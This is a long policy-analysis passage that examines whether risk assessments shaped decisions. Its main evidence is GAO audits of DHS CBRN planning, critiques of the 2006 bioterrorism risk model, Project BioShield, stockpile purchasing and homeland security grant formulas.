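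Patching also carries risk. In another survey, more than half of the professionals thought that badly executed patches posed a greater risk of instability than a data breach did. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world, at an estimated cost of $5.4 billion in the United States alone. Attackers never exploit most registered flaws, so leaving a system unpatched can be defensible. But waiting is dangerous for some flaws. Nurse cites an estimate that attackers exploit a quarter of high-risk flaws on the day they are published.

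Executives may have little involvement in decisions about cyber security. The credit agency Equifax failed to install an available patch, and the resulting breach in 2017 affected 147 million people. Its chief information officer later described patching as a "lower level responsibility that was six levels down" from him. Executives at a company like that could set a budget that reflects very little of what its security staff know.

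Nurse suggests that security teams can argue for a patch by telling business colleagues that planned downtime is likely to be shorter and more predictable than the outage after a breach. This is a rough version of the comparison that Gordon and Loeb formalised, but it omits their function S, which relates spending to the chance of a breach. The reasons in Nurse's review therefore help explain which repairs get done, but not how a company sets its total security budget.

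Nurse considers legal and regulatory requirements one of the strongest pressures to patch software, which is consistent with the trials that made the consequences of inaction worse. But he found little data on the effects of US orders and threats of enforcement. Organisations may also not know about official schemes. In 2024, fewer than 30% of British organisations were aware of Cyber Essentials, a set of five basic security controls, even though some government contracts require it.

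Interviews and surveys like these record what people remember and are willing to admit. A manager may cite regulation because it sounds responsible, or a lack of staff because they want a larger budget. Hennig and colleagues avoided part of this problem by scanning the websites first, so they knew that the 42 owners they interviewed had not made the repair, but they still relied on the owners' own explanations of why.

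### Small decisions and large ones

Repairing a server is quicker and cheaper than buying a vaccine stockpile, and a scan can show within a day whether the owner did it. Undelivered messages and recipients who lack the authority or staff to act probably hamper disaster planning at least as much as server repair, because larger decisions pass through more offices. The measured effects are much less transferable, and a gain of 11 or 13 percentage points among network operators is no basis for estimating how often a health department would change a purchase after reading a pandemic assessment.

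None of these experiments involved a decision to release an AI model. Randomising real releases would be difficult, because only a few companies build the most capable models and each makes few such decisions. Researchers could instead give executives different versions of an invented test report and ask whether they would release the model. But the executives would not face the loss of revenue or of a lead over competitors that delaying a real product can bring.

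## Audits of how US agencies used their risk assessments

Researchers can't randomly assign disaster plans to test whether risk assessments change them, but auditors can ask planners what they relied on and look for evidence of it in the files. In *Combating Terrorism* (1999), GAO questioned plans for a national medical stockpile because they lacked valid threat and risk assessments. By 2012, DHS had been producing such assessments for eight years, and GAO was checking whether the department used them.

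### How the auditors traced influence

GAO examined all 12 relevant interagency response plans that DHS had developed, along with seven capabilities (programmes and equipment for detecting or responding to a CBRN incident). It chose the seven as examples, using a government-wide database and interviews, so the findings about them cannot be generalised to the department's other capabilities.

The auditors interviewed the officials involved, looked for documents showing how an assessment had influenced a plan, and compared the plan with the assessment. In the chlorine city, they would ask the planners where the figure of 900 came from, look for the memo or draft that introduced it, and check it against the state's estimate. When officials said they had used an assessment but couldn't document how, GAO reported that it could not verify the claim.

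| Finding | Response plans | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments directly informed it | 2 | 1 |
| Assessments partly informed it | 0 | 2 |
| Officials said assessments informed it indirectly or partly, but GAO could not verify this | 7 | 3 |
| Officials did not use the assessments | 3 | 1 |
| Total | 12 | 7 |

Planners used the assessments directly in two plans because they thought the assessments were more accurate than the department's earlier planning assumptions. For seven other plans, officials said the assessments had given them background information before they began drafting, but that influence is unverified. In two of the three remaining cases, the officials had never heard of the assessments.

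BioWatch, which monitors the air in US cities for biological agents, was the only one of the capabilities with a direct link to the risk assessments. DHS used its assessments to confirm that BioWatch could generally detect the agents that posed the greatest risk. The check did not change BioWatch, and its value depends on what DHS would have done if the system had missed a high-ranking agent.

A detector that can find the right agents may still not be the best thing to buy. In a separate 2012 audit, GAO urged DHS to re-examine the need for the next generation of BioWatch, and the alternatives to it, before continuing the purchase. DHS accepted the recommendations but planned to keep buying while it carried them out, so any new analysis would be less likely to change the decision.

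Officials made at least some use of the assessments for every capability except one, whose mission did not require them.

### What the count can establish

GAO could verify some use of the risk assessments in 5 of the 19 cases. Officials claimed some use in another 10 and reported none in the remaining four. If they were right about those four, the true number is between 5 and 15. The audit is therefore much better evidence of how well agencies kept records than of whether the assessments influenced their decisions.

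Risk assessments will have influenced some decisions without leaving a record, but officials may also have overstated the assessments' influence. DHS guidance told officials that risk information should inform planning and spending, which gave them a reason to tell auditors that it had. Officials who said they had not used the assessments are more convincing, because they had nothing to gain by saying they had never heard of their own department's work.

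GAO also found that the plans and the assessments were generally consistent, but this is weak evidence that the assessments shaped the plans, especially when a plan is vaguely worded. Comparing successive editions of each plan would be a better test. If a plan adopted a new figure soon after an assessment introduced it, and no other document contained that figure, the assessment would be the likely source even without a memo saying so.

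Audits that rely more on users' opinions may reach more favourable conclusions. Domestic Preparedness summarises another GAO report, *DHS Risk Assessments Inform Owner and Operator Protection Efforts and Departmental Strategic Planning*, which covered 3 of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors and drew on private-sector representatives' views of how useful the assessments were. Infrastructure assessments may actually be more useful, since an owner can apply one to a particular site. But the representatives' opinions do not establish that the assessments changed what owners built or bought.

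The 2012 audit measured use, so it also leaves open whether the two directly informed plans were any better for it.

### Rules for making assessments, but not for using them

GAO concluded that DHS had no written procedure for when and how officials should use the assessments. Federal standards call for written procedures so that staff carry out what managers direct. DHS officials agreed that, without one, the department might not keep using the assessments consistently after individual officials left.

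In 2011 GAO had found a similar gap in how the government produced the assessments. DHS had no written procedures for either of the two kinds it made. A terrorism risk assessment compares many agents by threat, vulnerability and consequence. A material threat assessment estimates how many people would be exposed in a plausible and severe attack with one agent or one class of agents. It can lead to a material threat determination, which makes stockpile purchases possible. The health department also had no written procedures for the consequence models it built from the material threat assessments, and its officials wanted a larger part in DHS's work.

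The two departments fixed most of this within three years. By November 2012 both had signed a plan for producing material threat assessments, and in May 2013 they agreed to share data and expertise for modelling public-health responses. By February 2014 both had signed a strategy for terrorism risk assessments, which aimed in part to give officials guidance on using and interpreting the results.

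DHS also agreed in 2012 to write procedures for using the assessments in its own plans and investments, but in April 2016 officials told GAO that they had put that work on hold indefinitely. By then the department had signed arrangements for who contributed to an assessment, but it had no procedure for when planners should use one. One probable reason is that the health department had been asking for a say in how DHS made the assessments, while rules on their use would mainly have added work for DHS's own planners.

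GAO recommended only procedures on when and how officials "should consider using" the assessments. These would have created a formal link but would not have required officials to act on the results. Even so, a single page telling planners that the assessments existed, and asking them to note what they used, would have informed those who had never heard of them and left records for the next auditor.

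The Defense Department had a similar gap in its Chemical and Biological Defense Program, which involves 26 organisations. In 2015, GAO asked the department to update the programme's guidance and planning process to "fully institutionalize" the use of risk assessments. The department agreed, as DHS had three years earlier.

### A tool to estimate what each programme could achieve

DHS officials told GAO in 2016 that they wanted better tools before they wrote any procedures. Their project, the CBRN Mitigation Optimization and Net Assessment (MONA), had identified 102 DHS programmes that could have some effect on the risk of CBRN terrorism. Staff were estimating how much each programme could reduce that risk if fully implemented, so that the department could look for the combination that reduced it most.

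MONA was an attempt to evaluate ways to reduce the risk, which a ranking of hazards does not do. In slides presented in 2008, DHS had promised a set of tools for this purpose, alongside an integrated CBRN assessment that a presidential directive required at least every two years. Eight years later, officials described MONA as being in its early stages.

The estimates are hard to make and to use correctly. If one programme would stop half of all attacks and another, working independently, would stop half of those that remained, together they would stop three-quarters. Adding the two figures would wrongly give 100%. Both figures would also be too high if attackers switched to another agent or target. An estimate for a fully implemented programme doesn't show what the next $1 million would achieve. These difficulties help explain the delay, although DHS could have issued simple instructions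 in the meantime.

GAO closed its recommendation as unimplemented in 2016 because it was unclear if or when DHS would write the guidance, and GAO's account of MONA ends there. The Science and Technology Directorate, which ran the project, was still active in September 2026. *DHS plans ‘large investments’ in biosurveillance as it ramps up capabilities* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that the directorate wanted more testing sites, partnerships with industry and new internal roles to lead the work. Its officials said that emerging technologies were forcing them to rethink how the department detects biological agents, according to *DHS exploring new biosurveillance capabilities as biological threats evolve, officials say* (Graham, 2026). Buy-down estimates were supposed to guide investments like these.

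A separate DHS office for countering weapons of mass destruction ran BioWatch in 32 metropolitan areas in 2025, according to DHS's *CWMD 2025 Statistics*. Gary Peters, the senior Democrat on the Senate's homeland security committee, argued in 2026 that the Trump administration had weakened or dismantled key offices that prepare for such weapons. His report, which the committee announced in *Peters Report Finds Trump Administration Has Dismantled Critical Counterterrorism Infrastructure and Weaponized*, also counts more than 1,300 people removed from the parts of DHS that prevent and respond to terrorism. Peters is a partisan critic, but losing that many staff would make informal habits of consulting risk assessments less likely to survive. DHS officials had acknowledged this risk to GAO.

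### How the bioterrorism assessment worked, and what reviewers found wrong

Officials may have had good reason to ignore some of the assessments. The most prominent of these was the 2006 bioterrorism risk assessment, which was produced in response to a presidential directive and meant to guide biodefence spending. In *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), the National Research Council criticised it for mathematical and statistical mistakes that had "corrupted results", for models far more detailed than the data could support, and for how it represented terrorists.

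The assessment covered 28 biological agents. According to the chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security’s Biological Threat Risk*, analysts divided an attack into 17 stages, which included how often a group tries to attack, its choice of target and agent, production, transport and the US response. Experts estimated the probability of each possible outcome at each stage. Multiplying the probabilities along one path gave the probability of that scenario, and multiplying that by the expected deaths gave the scenario's contribution to the risk. The number of scenarios ranged from 1,184 for one agent to 192,928 for another. A typical scenario had a probability of around 1 in 10 billion and would kill tens of thousands of people. If it killed 50,000, it would add 0.000005 expected deaths to its agent's total.

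The committee's most serious objection was that the model treated attackers' choices as chance events. Terrorists made the choices at 12 of the 17 stages, but the model kept the probabilities of those choices fixed whatever else changed. The model's terrorists would not choose an agent more often if scientists discovered it was far deadlier than they had thought, or less often if the government stockpiled an effective vaccine against it. The committee wanted analysts to calculate these choices from the attackers' goals and the defences they could see, instead of asking experts for the probabilities in advance.

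Its second objection was that DHS presented each agent's risk as a share of the total for all agents. If three agents were expected to cause 600, 300 and 100 deaths, their shares would be 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If better detectors then cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds, the shares would stay the same, and the results would not show the improvement. If a vaccine instead halved deaths from the first agent alone, the third agent's share would rise from 0.1 to 0.14, although that agent would be no more dangerous than before.

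The committee also found an error in the formula for repeated attacks. If each further attack after the first success has a probability λ of succeeding, the expected number of successful attacks before the authorities stop the group is 1/(1 − λ), which is 10 when λ is 0.9. DHS had used 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², which gives about 1.25. When the committee pointed out the error, DHS's contractor supplied a new formula, 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², which gives 91 instead of 10.

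Some members of the committee repeated their criticisms in a journal article, *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008). They added that the model was hard to use and did not easily let officials test different scenarios or defences. They also argued that multiplying small probabilities would have made the attacks of 11 September 2001 look insignificant. This argument is weaker than the rest, because any exact sequence of choices looks improbable beforehand and the model adds thousands of sequences together. A much greater fault is that the model keeps the probabilities fixed when defences change.

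### The department's reply

DHS (2008) rebutted a draft of the review at length. It admitted the error in the repeated-attack formula, calling it typographical, but said the error had no effect on the results. The formula only scaled how often attacks began, so the error cancelled out when DHS divided each agent's risk by the total. The committee disliked this way of presenting the results most, but it kept the error from affecting the rankings. DHS added that even without this division, the results would have been wrong by a factor of two, not the factor of ten that the committee calculated.

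DHS said that the intelligence analysts who supplied the probabilities had already considered terrorists' aims and abilities. It also objected that the committee's preferred model assumed attackers would know which choices cause the most harm, when the US government could not always predict this. A realistic model would need data on what attackers believed, which intelligence agencies did not have. DHS asked two risk analysts to poll leading experts, and the analysts found real disagreement about whether event trees were suitable for analyzing terrorism.

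These points are reasonable for a snapshot of the risk, but they don't help an official compare defences, because a new vaccine or detector can lead attackers to choose a different agent. The 2006 assessment tested ways to reduce risk by varying the figures for intercepting attackers and treating victims, but not the attackers' choice of agent.

DHS had a stronger case on the disease models. It said the committee had reviewed a design being discussed for 2008, whereas in 2006 DHS had used that type of model only for the six contagious agents. Parnell and colleagues seem to have made the same mistake when they complained that the data could not support the model's detail even for anthrax, since DHS said anthrax was one of the 22 agents it had modelled differently.

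The committee and DHS also disagreed about uncertainty. The committee proved that replacing each range of probabilities with its average would leave the expected deaths unchanged. For example, a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 30% gives the same expected deaths as one known to be 20%. DHS answered that leaders needed to see the range, or they would think the ranking was more certain than it was. The committee was right about the calculation, but the range matters to an official deciding whether to fund more research on an agent.

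DHS reported that its customer on the White House's Homeland Security Council had told the committee he was satisfied with the relative rankings and found them useful. This answers the criticism that nobody could use the product, but not the criticism that it couldn't show whether a defence had reduced the risk. DHS said it could restore the absolute figures at the "push of a button", so it is harder to see why it left them out.

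Outsiders cannot settle every disputed point because the 2006 assessment was classified. DHS was defending its own work, and the committee's chairman had developed one of the proposed replacements. In its 2007 interim report, the committee called the method "adequate but incomplete", but in its 2008 draft it advised against basing decisions on the method until DHS had corrected the faults. The committee said it had seen the full assessment only after issuing the interim report, but DHS said it had sent copies to the chairman and another key member months earlier.

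In its official comment on the published review, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations and said it had already made several of the changes for the 2008 edition. Parnell and colleagues replied that none of the additions in that edition would alter their findings. In a separate 2010 review, the Council advised placing only low confidence in most DHS risk analyses, which favours the critics. Some inputs improved later. DHS officials told GAO that laboratory research had updated the assessment's data on eight agents since 2010.

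### Did the planners have reason to ignore it?

In September 2008, when the final review came out, a DHS spokeswoman told Fox News that the department had used the assessment to set priorities for research and for investment in detection. She said several federal agencies had also used it to help decide which drugs to buy for the national stockpile. The claim is plausible, since the assessment ranked agents for drug development, based on the deaths each might cause and how well existing treatments worked. The ranking did not account for how close researchers were to a better treatment. But she was defending a programme with a budget of $4.9 million in 2006, and the published account gives no example of a drug or research project whose priority changed.

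If she was right, the assessment influenced purchases while a committee of scientists was advising against using it for decisions. On that committee's view, this would be more worrying than agencies leaving other assessments unused.

The flaws are a poor explanation for what GAO found. Planners who had never heard of the assessments could not have rejected them for bad mathematics. The bioterrorism study was only one of more than 20 assessments, and its worst faults mattered less for response plans than for spending. Response planners assume that an attack has happened and need to know how many people will need treatment and where, so a wrong estimate of which agent terrorists would choose does them little harm.

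For the same reason, a ranking without units was of little use to planners. A material threat assessment, which estimates how many people one severe attack would expose, is much closer to what they need. The Council's committee received no briefing on those assessments, so its criticisms are not a reason to ignore them. An official dividing a research budget among pathogens had better grounds for ignoring the bioterrorism ranking, especially after 2008.

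### Cybersecurity: an executive in place, a process missing

Civilian agencies had a similar gap between assessing cyber risks and acting on them. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2019) compares the policies of 23 agencies with the main practices in federal guidance. All but one had appointed a cybersecurity risk executive, but none had fully adopted all the other practices. Sixteen lacked a complete strategy, which should set out how much risk the agency will tolerate. Seventeen lacked complete policies for assessing, responding to and monitoring risk. Eleven lacked a complete process for combining the risks of individual systems into an agency-wide assessment.

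Thirteen agencies had no full process for connecting cybersecurity with enterprise risk management, in which leaders consider all of an agency's major risks together. Without that connection, a cybersecurity executive may know that a payment system is vulnerable while the leaders who decide what to fund use a list of risks that omits it. Equifax had much the same problem when responsibility for patching was six levels below its chief information officer.

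Almost every agency had appointed an executive, which is the easiest of these steps. The others require staff and decisions about whose work comes first. All 23 agencies told GAO that they had trouble hiring and keeping key cybersecurity managers, 19 had trouble balancing security against day-to-day operations, and 18 struggled to get good data on risk.

Agencies acted on this audit far more than DHS had on the one in 2012. GAO made 58 recommendations, one to the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) and the rest to the agencies. Forty-five of these went to OMB and 17 of the agencies, and GAO has since closed 42 of those 45 as implemented. Some took years, and the Environmental Protection Agency did not show until April 2026 that it had a process for assessing risk across the whole agency. Two of the three still open concern the Transportation Department's strategy and its policy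 on department-wide assessments, and the third is for OMB to help agencies share successful approaches.

DHS carried out both cybersecurity recommendations that GAO made to it in 2019. It produced a cybersecurity risk strategy in 2021, and by January 2023 its chief information officer was represented on a committee overseeing all the department's risks. But it never wrote the recommended procedure for its CBRN assessments. Outside pressure may explain the difference. Federal law and a 2017 executive order required every agency to take a risk-based approach to cybersecurity, and GAO labeled both cybersecurity recommendations "priority". The CBRN recommendation concerned only one department, and much of the relevant material was classified.

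These closures mostly reflect new documents and committees. In September 2025, for example, GAO accepted Labor Department policies that require staff to consider risk when deciding which security weaknesses to fix first. An auditor can confirm that the policies exist by reading them, but would need dated records of each repair from before and after they took effect to tell whether staff now fix the dangerous weaknesses sooner.

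## Spending records for medical stockpiles and preparedness grants

Purchases are better documented than policies because a contract lists a date, price and quantity, which outsiders can compare with what an assessment recommended. The comparison is easiest for medical countermeasures (drugs, vaccines and equipment that protect people from epidemics and from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear agents), because US law requires assessments at several points before the government buys them.

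### Project BioShield: permission to buy

Governments are almost the only customers for a smallpox treatment, so companies have little reason to develop one. In 2004 Congress created Project BioShield, which lets the health department promise to buy a countermeasure that may still need up to ten years of development. *The Project BioShield Act*, from the Congressional Research Service, lists what must happen before the department can sign a contract. The Department of Homeland Security must first issue a material threat determination for the agent. The health department then assesses how exposure would affect the public and decides which countermeasures are necessary. For an unapproved product, the health secretary must also conclude from the data that approval can reasonably be expected within ten years.

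The rule has an effect, as nerve agent funding shows. By July 2009, DHS had issued determinations for 13 agents, according to GAO's *Project BioShield Act* (2009). Volatile nerve agents were not among them, although the health department had included them in its plan and was paying for nerve agent treatments from other funds. By June 2014, DHS had issued the determination and the health department had awarded a BioShield contract for a nerve agent countermeasure. Few other records connect a formal finding with a purchase so clearly. But the health department was already pursuing these treatments, so the determination may have changed which account the money came from more than whether anyone bought them.

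A DHS threat determination allows a BioShield purchase but doesn't require one. DHS issued determinations for anthrax, smallpox, botulism and radiological and nuclear agents in 2004, and for nine more agents in 2006, including plague, typhus and the Ebola virus. In 2009, all seven countermeasures with BioShield support were for threats DHS had identified in 2004. In 2014, there was still no BioShield contract for plague, typhus or Ebola.

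In some cases there may have been no product worth buying. There was also less money to spend, because Congress cancelled or transferred $2.291 billion (41%) of the $5.593 billion it had set aside for the ten years to 2013. About $1.8 billion of the diverted money paid for the advanced development of other countermeasures, which was reasonable if few products were ready to buy. Another $304 million went to basic research and $137 million to pandemic influenza.

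Much of the money for Ebola came after an outbreak. Eight years after the determination, a large epidemic began in West Africa, and Congress passed emergency funding. The health department later used $477 million of it to buy countermeasures for the national stockpile. In July 2026, the licensed products still worked only against the Zaire species of the virus. An outbreak of another species, Bundibugyo, was under way, and the department planned to start developing countermeasures for it "as needed".

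### The anthrax vaccine contract

The first BioShield purchase met the legal conditions but produced no usable vaccine. In November 2004 the health department agreed to pay VaxGen, a small biotechnology company, $879 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine. The department ended the contract in December 2006, after VaxGen missed a critical milestone.

GAO's *Project Bioshield* (2007) attributes the failure to three main causes. First, the department awarded the contract while VaxGen was still at an early stage of development and had many manufacturing problems left to solve. Second, VaxGen agreed to supply 25 million doses within two years, which GAO considered unrealistic even for a larger manufacturer. VaxGen lacked in-house expertise and had few ways to raise more money. Third, neither side knew at the start what data regulators would require before allowing emergency use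 of the vaccine, and the department's plans for using it changed over time.

A better estimate of the anthrax threat would not have prevented this. The determination established that anthrax was dangerous enough to justify a purchase, but the department also needed to know whether this company could make this vaccine by the deadline. At least half the price of a BioShield contract depends on delivery, so taxpayers did not lose the full $879 million, and the main loss was probably the two years.

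The department then spent $700 million of BioShield money on 29 million doses of the older, licensed vaccine. GAO warned that more than $100 million worth of vaccine in the stockpile could expire each year from 2008, and advised the department to share its stock with the armed forces, which used the vaccine in large quantities. In March 2008, the department signed a sharing agreement with the Department of Defense. GAO had also recommended stating all critical requirements at the start of future purchases, but it closed that recommendation as not implemented.

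### How the stockpile reviews were supposed to guide buying

The health department keeps many of these products in the Strategic National Stockpile. Congress first funded the stockpile in 1999, and it now covers natural outbreaks as well as attacks. The department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR) has run it since 2018. An annual review is supposed to determine what ASPR buys.

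GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) describes how officials chose stockpile purchases in fiscal years 2015 to 2019. In a review, experts from several agencies scored each countermeasure on five weighted criteria: how critical it was in an emergency, how many threats it could address, how well it worked, how easy it was to maintain and how easy it was to use. The review also recommended a quantity for each type of product, based on threat assessments and on scenarios that specified how many people would need treatment. Stockpile officials turned the recommendations into a priced list of purchases, which senior health officials cut to fit the expected budget. The reduced list became a budget request. If Congress provided less than requested, officials revised the list again.

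The cycle took about three years. Officials examined the stock in March 2016, finished the review in May 2017 and used it for purchases in fiscal year 2019.

This link was much stronger than the one DHS had for its response plans. A reader with access to the documents could trace one recommendation from the review to the purchase list and then to a contract.

After 2017, ASPR reorganised the group of experts behind the reviews, partly because of complaints that the group was too slow. Nobody in the agency remained responsible for completing the reviews, and the agency produced none from 2017 to 2019, although the law required them. Those reviews should have guided purchases in fiscal years 2020 to 2022, but officials relied instead on the 2016 review and on instructions from the head of the agency.

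The gap may have affected fewer purchases than it seems. Most recommended types and quantities were the same in the 2015 and 2021 reviews, and officials said they kept them stable because manufacturers need to know what the government will want. By the reasoning in the example with agents A and B, a review that nearly always repeats the previous one has little value as new information. It can still stop officials from making arbitrary changes. ASPR produced its 2020 review without the usual experts and raised the recommended quantities of three products, then returned them to the 2016 levels a year later. Officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told GAO that the changes lacked a clear rationale.

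### Why anthrax and smallpox took most of the money

From fiscal year 2015 to 2021, the health department committed about $4.8 billion to countermeasures for the stockpile, excluding COVID-19 relief money. Nearly $3.5 billion of that, or about three-quarters, went to countermeasures against anthrax and smallpox.

Anthrax and smallpox had been official priorities for years, but so had other threats for which few products were available. The early purchases then led to repeat purchases because the products expire. An anthrax vaccine lasts four years and a smallpox antiviral lasts seven. Maintaining a $400 million stock of vaccine that lasts four years would cost an average of $100 million a year. Stockpile officials said that replacing expired products had left little money for the new ones that the reviews recommended.

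Officials also wanted to keep the manufacturers in business. The 2016 review named five products that the government should buy partly to keep production lines open. Four were for anthrax and smallpox, all from one manufacturer, and they cost $1.7 billion over the seven years. An auditor could count these purchases as traceable influence because they followed the review, but the review's reason for them was the risk of losing a supplier, so they are little evidence that anthrax was more dangerous than a hazard that received less money.

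By July 2021 the stockpile held most of the types of countermeasure that the 2016 review had recommended, but less than the recommended quantity of most of them. The public version of GAO's report omits the figures for security reasons, so outsiders can't tell how large the shortfalls were.

Officials blamed the budget, which did fall short of estimated needs. The administration's experts estimated that the stockpile would need $1.8 billion in fiscal year 2022 to maintain its stock and take over products that other programmes had developed, but it received $845 million. One official said that reaching every recommended quantity would have cost billions of dollars a year more than the stockpile's budget.

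The largest cuts to stockpile funding came before the budget request reached Congress, when health officials and the White House weighed the stockpile against other priorities and asked for less than the reviews implied was needed. The department admitted in its 2019 budget documents that its request would not pay for the recommended quantities. In most years since 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the president requested.

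The budget sometimes changed the recommendations as well. The 2015 review proposed holding less anthrax vaccine and fewer antibiotics to save money. The 2020 and 2021 reviews instead assumed unlimited funds and recommended closing every gap, without ranking the gaps or estimating the cost. An official with $800 million to spend could not use these recommendations to choose between two purchases.

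### What COVID-19 bought

In fiscal years 2020 and 2021, the department committed $6.1 billion of COVID-19 relief money to supplies for the stockpile. That was more than it had spent on countermeasures from its other funds in seven years, and over four times as much per year. About $5.5 billion of that went to ventilators and protective equipment such as masks and gowns. From 2015 to 2019, the department had spent about $33 million on ventilators and placed no order above $1 million for protective equipment.

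The missing reviews don't explain the shortages of early 2020, because a review in 2017 would have guided purchases only from October 2019, far too late to fill a warehouse before the pandemic. Only the earlier reviews could have made a difference, and the agency completed those on time. Their recommended quantities are secret, so the public record doesn't show whether the experts asked for many more masks and didn't get them, or never asked.

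Spending after an event can be sensible, because a mask is worth far more once a pandemic has begun than when the chance of one was a few per cent a year. Assessments are useful because they let officials buy earlier, when supplies are plentiful. In 2020 the nationwide need for critical supplies quickly exceeded what the stockpile held, and ASPR delayed delivery of some of its own purchases so that manufacturers could sell to other buyers.

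During the emergency, purchases also came before assessments, the reverse of the usual order. ASPR added products that the stockpile had never held, including nasal swabs, and by the 2021 review it had still not set recommended quantities for them. Together with the Ebola funding, this suggests that events affect how much the US government spends more than assessments do. Assessments have more influence over how officials divide a routine budget. However, two emergencies are a small sample, and officials may have prevented or contained other outbreaks with supplies that an assessment led them to buy.

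### Better reviews, smaller requests

ASPR has carried out all three recommendations GAO made in 2022. It sent Congress new reviews in May 2023 and March 2024 that ranked threats and products, compared stocks with recommended quantities and showed what current funding could buy. In June 2024 it adopted procedures that gave other agencies defined roles in the reviews and required equal consideration for products whether or not the government had paid to develop them. GAO concluded that these changes would help Congress make decisions, which is plausible. But it closed the recommendations because of the new documents and briefings, and did not report that any purchase had changed.

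The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) reports that many provisions of the main preparedness law expired in September 2023, and that Congress had extended several of them only until 30 September 2025. ASPR still had to publish a five-year budget plan by 15 March each year, but after its March 2024 plan it did not publish another until July 2026.

That plan, ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), estimates that four health agencies need $66.9 billion for fiscal years 2025 to 2029. If annual funding stays at the level the president proposed for 2026, they will be $33.5 billion short. The stockpile received $980 million in 2025, and the president proposed $750 million for 2026, a cut of nearly a quarter. ASPR's professional estimate for the stockpile in 2027 is $2.05 billion.

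These estimates of need are meant to exclude competing priorities, and agencies have an obvious interest in making them large. But ASPR reduced its estimates for an anthrax vaccine, a smallpox vaccine and two Ebola treatments because the earlier figures were out of line with past appropriations or with what manufacturers could produce. Adjusting for manufacturing capacity is realistic, but if an agency lowers its stated need because Congress has never paid for it, the gap between need and funding narrows on paper while the country is no better protected.

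The planned purchases are more varied. Anthrax and smallpox account for 44% of the $2.8 billion projected cost of restocking 13 products that are moving from Project BioShield to the stockpile's own budget. This share is not directly comparable with the earlier three-quarters, because it leaves out products that the stockpile already bought for itself. Across all four agencies, pandemic influenza accounts for the largest sum of any single threat, which fits the experts' view that new respiratory diseases are among the highest priorities.

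It is too early to say whether the improved reviews have changed spending. The proposed increases that ASPR ties to the 2024 review begin in fiscal year 2027, so that year's budget is the first fair test. Some of the responsibility may shift to states and local governments, since ASPR (2025) reported that the stockpile had begun helping them build their own stocks.

### Turning a risk score into grant money

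DHS has gone further than the health department by using a formula to convert risk scores into grant amounts. Its Homeland Security Grant Program gave states and cities about $1.7 billion in fiscal year 2007, mostly through one grant for all 56 states and territories and another for urban areas at high risk of terrorism. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2008) explains how DHS calculated the awards.

DHS gave each state and urban area a score of up to 100, using these weights in 2007:

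| Part of the score | Weight | What DHS counted |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 20% | Intelligence on plots and planning by international terrorists |
| Population | 40% | Residents, and for cities also commuters, visitors and density |
| Economy | 20% | Value of goods and services produced |
| Infrastructure | 15% | Critical sites, with the most important weighted three times as heavily |
| National security | 5% | Military bases, defence industry and border crossings |

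Officials from other states and cities then scored how effective each applicant's proposed projects were likely to be. DHS used the risk score to set a provisional award, then raised or lowered it by a percentage that depended on the effectiveness score.

DHS also divided the money for cities into two pools. In 2007 the six areas with the highest risk shared $410.8 million (55%), and the other 39 shared $336.1 million. The average award was about $68 million in the top group and $8.6 million in the other, so a small difference in score between the sixth and seventh cities could have made a very large difference in their funding.

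The formula had no real measure of vulnerability. DHS reasoned that terrorists could move freely around the country, so it gave every place the same vulnerability value of 1.0. Because the formula multiplied by this value, the scores depended entirely on threat and consequences. Suppose two cities have the same threat and potential damage, but an attack would succeed 20% of the time in one and 60% in the other. The expected loss would be three times as high in the second city, but both would receive the same score.

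GAO recommended that DHS measure differences in vulnerability, and DHS agreed. DHS had not done so when GAO reviewed the 2009 grants, and officials said the new round had come too soon after the last one. If vulnerability counted, a city that used its grant well and became less vulnerable could lose money the next year, though DHS did not give this as a reason for holding vulnerability constant. But without vulnerability, the score mostly measured how much each place had to lose, because 80% of it was based on population, the economy and important sites.

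Congress also limited how much the scores could affect funding. For 2008 it guaranteed each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico at least 0.375% of the combined funds for the two grants. These minimums committed 19.5% of the total regardless of the scores, although the larger states would have received more than the minimum anyway.

Policy choices also affected grants to cities. In 2008 a new law required DHS to assess whole metropolitan areas instead of a city and the ten miles around it, which changed the rankings. DHS raised the number of eligible areas from 45 to 60, partly so that every area with a grant in 2007 would keep one. No area lost its grant, but the average award outside the top group fell to about $6.6 million.

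GAO considered DHS's method generally reasonable. The method also made the assessment's influence on awards easy to trace, because anyone with the data could change a city's threat score and recalculate its award. No such check is possible for a plan that officials say an assessment "informed". But the results did not show how much each extra dollar would reduce risk. The reviewers' scores gave some indication of this, though they also reflected how well a project matched official plans and whether it involved cooperation with neighbours. DHS used four different formulas between 2001 and 2008, so the weights from that period are a poor guide to current awards.

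### Paying for preparedness without measuring it

In fiscal year 2024 the health department gave $654 million in preparedness grants to state and local public health agencies through CDC, and $240 million through ASPR to prepare hospitals and other health services. It has also published a list of 19 capabilities that it says these agencies and services need in an emergency, such as treating a surge of patients or testing large numbers of samples for a new pathogen.

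GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2026) found that neither agency running the grants collects or analyses information on whether recipients can meet the capabilities or where they fall short. The agencies do check that recipients complete the required activities over five years, 34 for the public health grant and 29 for the hospital grant. These include plans, exercises and an assessment of the recipient's five greatest risks. If the chlorine city received these grants, the department could find out that it had assessed its risks and held an exercise, but not whether its hospitals could treat 900 people.

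Under the previous grant rules, the department asked recipients to assess their own capabilities every year and report any obstacles. The agencies dropped this requirement in 2024 to reduce paperwork, and CDC officials said that results were hard to standardise because places face different threats. These objections are fair, and recipients may not assess themselves candidly when they report to the agency that funds them, but the agencies did not replace the assessments with another measure. Officials in three of the eight places that GAO examined said that scarce money would now go to the required activities, which could leave some capabilities neglected. All eight places still considered the capabilities relevant, though they are not a representative sample.

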